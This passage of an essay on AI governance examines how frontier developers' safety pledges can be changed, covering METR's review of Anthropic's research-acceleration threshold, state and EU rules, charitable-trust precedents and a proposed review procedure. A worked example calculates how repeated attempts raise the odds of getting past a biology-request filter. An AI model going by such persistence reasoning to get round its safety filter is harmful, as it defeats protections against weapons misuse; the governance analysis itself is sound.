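The terms improved in October, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish evidence that would help criminals or competitors. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic could still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

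METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

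Anthropic's threshold for accelerated AI research is a doubling of the rate of progress. In the public version of an August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the private version that it was plausible the true factor was above 2, and METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

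METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this. A developer below its threshold has no burdensome promise to escape, so whoever reports whether the threshold has been crossed can keep the question of release from coming up.

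Outsiders still cannot properly check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR partly addressed this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what was withheld but have to trust METR about what it shows.

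Better access would not have fully settled the matter either. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on a broad index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. These results neither prove nor rule out a doubling, so a judge would treat the threshold as met only if the burden were on showing that progress had not doubled. The pledge therefore has to specify who gets the benefit of the doubt.

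In this case the company and at least one evaluator came to agree. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

The review of the August report came out just over 16 weeks after the date of the models it discussed. That is fast for an investigation of this depth, but too slow for a developer that wants to launch a model next month. When Anthropic commissions a full outside review under its policy, it asks for comments within 30 days. That deadline would suit a request for release from a pledge better.

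Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to judge Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR has only about 35 employees and has disclosed that some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR takes no money from the laboratories it evaluates but accepts free use of their models. Anthropic could also end the arrangement at any time.

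METR's record counters part of this criticism. METR rejected the reasoning in one Risk Report and found another misleading on an important number, which a captured reviewer would probably not have done. The criticism about power is correct, though, because METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing a finding but cannot stop a launch or block a policy change.

### Scorecards

Researchers who work only from public documents can judge a company without its permission. The 2025 study of the White House commitments used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. These were the original fifteen and Apple, which joined in 2024. The average score was about 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On the promise to protect model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

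The study measured whether companies had shown that they kept their promises. A company that scored zero for protecting its weights may therefore have had excellent security but published nothing about it, and some secrecy about security is sensible. This kind of measure is still useful for judging claims of release, since anyone can check whether a developer gave notice, named a reason and published evidence.

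The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. In its 2025 editions, a panel of outside experts gave companies letter grades on subjects such as risk assessment and governance, using public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. By comparing companies, the summer 2026 edition could identify an industry-wide reversal of bans on military use, which a review of one developer would not have shown.

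An overall grade is weak evidence of whether a company kept a particular pledge, though. A company could drop a promise to pause, publish better test results in the same year and end up with the same grade. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI, which gives developers an easy reason to dismiss its verdicts.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each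 violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar rules on frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Auditors with access to internal records could find broken promises that outsiders would miss.

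These laws treat breaking a framework very differently from changing it. A developer that skips a test it promised may have to pay a fine. If it instead deletes the test from its framework, publishes the new version and gives an honest reason, it has probably complied. State officials can punish a false justification, but they have no general power to reject a poor one. The deadline for publishing also runs from the change, whereas a country that claims changed circumstances under a treaty normally has to give notice first.

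The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give their frameworks and any updates to the European Commission's AI Office, with a record of what they changed and why. OpenAI has committed to assess its framework at least every 12 months and to write a plan for fixing any failure to follow the code.

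The Commission has more power to refuse than any other public authority discussed here. It can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could use these powers against a developer whose new framework left a serious danger uncontrolled, even if the developer had explained the change candidly.

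No U.S. federal statute requires developers to publish or follow a safety framework. According to Anthropic, companies promised the White House in September 2026 that they would work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that pledge has no enforcement mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, such as a company advertising a safeguard it has already abandoned. But a company that openly withdraws a pledge it made sincerely has probably deceived nobody, even if its reasons are bad.

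Securities law protects investors from false statements about matters that would affect their decisions. It can also make facts public. For example, Anthropic stated that it had met its research threshold in a filing for its share offering, not in its newsroom. But investors mainly want to know how a pledge affects the company's value, so accurate disclosure to them does not make abandoning the pledge fair to the public.

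### Why vague promises are safer to publish

Suppose one developer's framework promises 30 days of outside testing before each launch, while another's promises "appropriate" testing. Both test a model for 25 days. Only the developer that gave a number has clearly broken its framework, although the public got the same protection from both. That developer's lawyers will probably suggest removing the number from the next version.

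Securities cases create a similar incentive, because a company that describes its values in general terms is legally safer than one that states exactly what it will do. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation into his conduct, and shareholders sued because the company had promoted its ethical standards. A federal appeals court ruled for the company in 2017, partly because it regarded the code of ethics as aspirational.

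Developers have also begun to separate what the law requires from what they hope to do. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. One innocent reason for the separation is that statutes use their own definitions. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, counts a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident as severe, a much lower threshold than in its Preparedness Framework. But the separation also makes the more ambitious promises harder to enforce, although California's ban on misleading statements may still cover some of what developers write about them.

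A strict trigger can discourage developers from being honest as well as from being precise. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration would require costly safeguards or even a pause.

Legislators could reduce these incentives by specifying what every framework must contain, such as numerical thresholds and minimum testing times. They could also let a developer off with a warning if it promptly reports a small, harmless lapse. The developer that tested for 25 days would then lose little by having promised 30. The problem is also limited because a $1 million fine is minor for a company with billions in revenue, though the company may lose customers if it is found in breach.

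### How courts change a charity's purpose

Charitable trusts, like public pledges, exist for the public, so no individual beneficiary can consent to a change. Courts therefore decide whether trustees may depart from the terms, and the state's attorney general usually represents the public. Trustees must ask the court first and follow the existing terms while they wait.

American courts use two doctrines to modify charitable gifts. Under cy-près, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible", a court can redirect a gift whose purpose has become unlawful, impossible or impracticable to achieve, or, in many states, wasteful. Under equitable deviation, the court keeps the purpose but changes the terms for pursuing it because of circumstances the donor did not anticipate.

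*Jackson v. Phillips* (1867) concerned $10,000 that a Boston man had left to build public support for ending slavery in the United States. After the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, the Massachusetts court redirected the money to educating people who had been enslaved, rather than returning it to his heirs. By the same reasoning, a developer whose promised safeguard no longer serves a purpose should put the effort into the most similar safeguard that does.

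Courts are much less receptive to trustees who just think they could do more good another way. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth about $10 million to help people in Marin County, a wealthy area near San Francisco. A takeover then multiplied the shares' value many times. The San Francisco Foundation, which managed the money, asked to spend some of it in poorer counties. The attorney general opposed the request, and a California court refused it in 1986 because the money could still do good in Marin, and a more efficient use elsewhere was not enough reason to move it. A developer that defends breaking a pledge only on the grounds of net benefit is making the same argument as the foundation.

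The Barnes Foundation had more success when it asked a court to change the terms of its trust. Albert Barnes had required his art collection to stay in its gallery outside Philadelphia, but by 2002 the foundation was running out of money and wanted to move the collection into the city. The judge asked for evidence on whether less drastic steps, such as selling other property, would save the gallery, and approved the move in 2004 only after finding that they would not. He also criticized the attorney general's office for supporting the foundation instead of testing its case. Public officials can also be poor judges if they simply adopt the applicant's view.

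### OpenAI's restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and it later set up a for-profit company to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of that company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because the nonprofit held its assets for a charitable purpose. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control.

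The two attorneys general accepted a revised plan in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it significantly changes its governance.

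OpenAI negotiated its restructuring with officials, and no court ruled on the plan. The company did not have to prove that its original structure had become impracticable, as it might have had to under charitable-trust law. It mainly argued that it needed to raise far more capital. Officials let it change in exchange for conditions that the public could not have obtained for itself. The bargaining took months instead of years, but it happened largely in private, so outsiders cannot tell what else the officials could have won.

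The arrangement also depended on OpenAI's unusual history. An attorney general has no comparable authority over a pledge by an ordinary company such as Google, because the company holds no charitable assets.

Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI who had donated tens of millions of dollars to it, sued in 2024 to enforce the original promise. He argued, among other things, that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust by turning it toward profit. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. In May the jury found that he had waited too long to sue, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding, and OpenAI won. Musk said he would appeal.

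The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI broke a promise to the public, because the claim failed on timing. Musk was also an awkward representative for the public, since he owned a competing AI company by the time he sued. A court can compel testimony and order remedies, which no outside evaluator can do, but it hears only the cases that people bring, and it may take years to rule on a model that is obsolete within months.

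### A procedure for deciding requests

A developer could combine the strengths of these judges without waiting for a new law. It would write a procedure into its pledge for any change that weakens a safeguard:

1. It gives 90 days' public notice of which promise it wants to change, and how.
2. It states its ground, such as that the promise has lost its purpose, that performance is impossible or that another safeguard would protect people better. Lost revenue alone does not qualify.
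3. It publishes its evidence, including the evidence against its request, and gives the unredacted version to a reviewer.
4. The reviewer, whom the developer does not choose alone, reports within 30 days on whether the evidence supports the stated ground. It also reports whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's mind.
5. The old promise stays in force until someone with the power to refuse has made a decision. At Anthropic this could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and at OpenAI the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.
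6. Any permission expires after a set time, when the developer has to restore the promise or apply again.

A company's trustees and directors are imperfect judges, but they can act faster than a court and, unlike METR, could have the power to refuse a request for release. The outside reviewer makes it harder for executives to mislead them. Regulators would receive a copy of the request, and under California's law a false statement in it could lead to a fine.

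Suppose a developer has promised not to launch a model until its filter blocks 99% of dangerous biology requests, but the filter blocks only 95%. A rival has just published the weights of a similar model with no filter at all. On March 1 the developer gives notice that it wants to launch at 95%, arguing that the rival's model has defeated the purpose of the promise. It submits test results for both models on ten tasks involved in making a biological weapon.

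The reviewer repeats the tests. The rival's model is as helpful as the developer's on eight tasks, but much less helpful on the two hardest. The reviewer also works out what the weaker filter would mean for someone who keeps trying. If attempts are independent, the chance of getting past the filter at least once in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% at a 95% block rate, and 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18% at 99%

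On March 31 the reviewer publishes its conclusions but keeps the tasks secret, because a description of them could help an attacker.

The trustees accept that a better filter would prevent little harm on the eight tasks, but they find that the promise still matters for the other two. They refuse the request as it stands but allow a version that the developer has retrained to be no more helpful than the rival's model on those two tasks, once the reviewer has confirmed this. The developer may launch that version on May 30, and its permission lasts until November 30. It can then apply again, but must report what it has done to improve the filter.

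If the developer had asked only because the delay was costing it $500 million, the trustees would have rejected the request without any tests.

### Objections to the procedure

In a fast-moving industry, a developer might lose customers during a ninety-day review, and a few requests are urgent. If publishing promised test results would reveal how to attack a widely used model, the developer should not have to wait three months to withhold them. When keeping a promise would endanger people, the procedure could allow an immediate suspension of a few weeks, followed by the full review. Changes that tighten a safeguard would need no permission. In other cases the delay is easier to defend, because a developer that promised to pause has already agreed to accept delay.

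Secrecy is a harder problem. McCandlish argued that the evidence Anthropic redacted could show other laboratories how to go faster, and if he is right, publishing it would increase the risk that the pledge was meant to reduce. But a developer can also use confidentiality to hide a weak case. Mowshowitz suggested Congress subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report. Giving a small group of legislators or officials access to the unredacted file would not satisfy everyone, but they could at least check whether the redacted evidence supported the reviewer's conclusion.

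Reviewers may also grow too close to the companies they review. Developers could pay into a common fund that assigns reviewers, so no reviewer depends on pleasing one client. Anthropic already excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. The company also acknowledges in its policy that no well-established organizations exist for this kind of work. Rotating reviews among a handful of groups would not help much if they shared staff and donors. Tests that others can repeat would reduce dependence on any one reviewer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that such tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

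The most serious objection is that developers would make fewer pledges if pledges were harder to leave. Suppose developers now keep 30% of their costly pledges, and the procedure would raise that to 80%. If the pledges were equally valuable, the public would still be better off as long as developers made more than 37.5% as many as before (0.3 ÷ 0.8). Nobody knows the real figures, and developers might stop making the most valuable pledges. A law could require developers to make the core pledges, but legislators would then have to update them as the technology changed.
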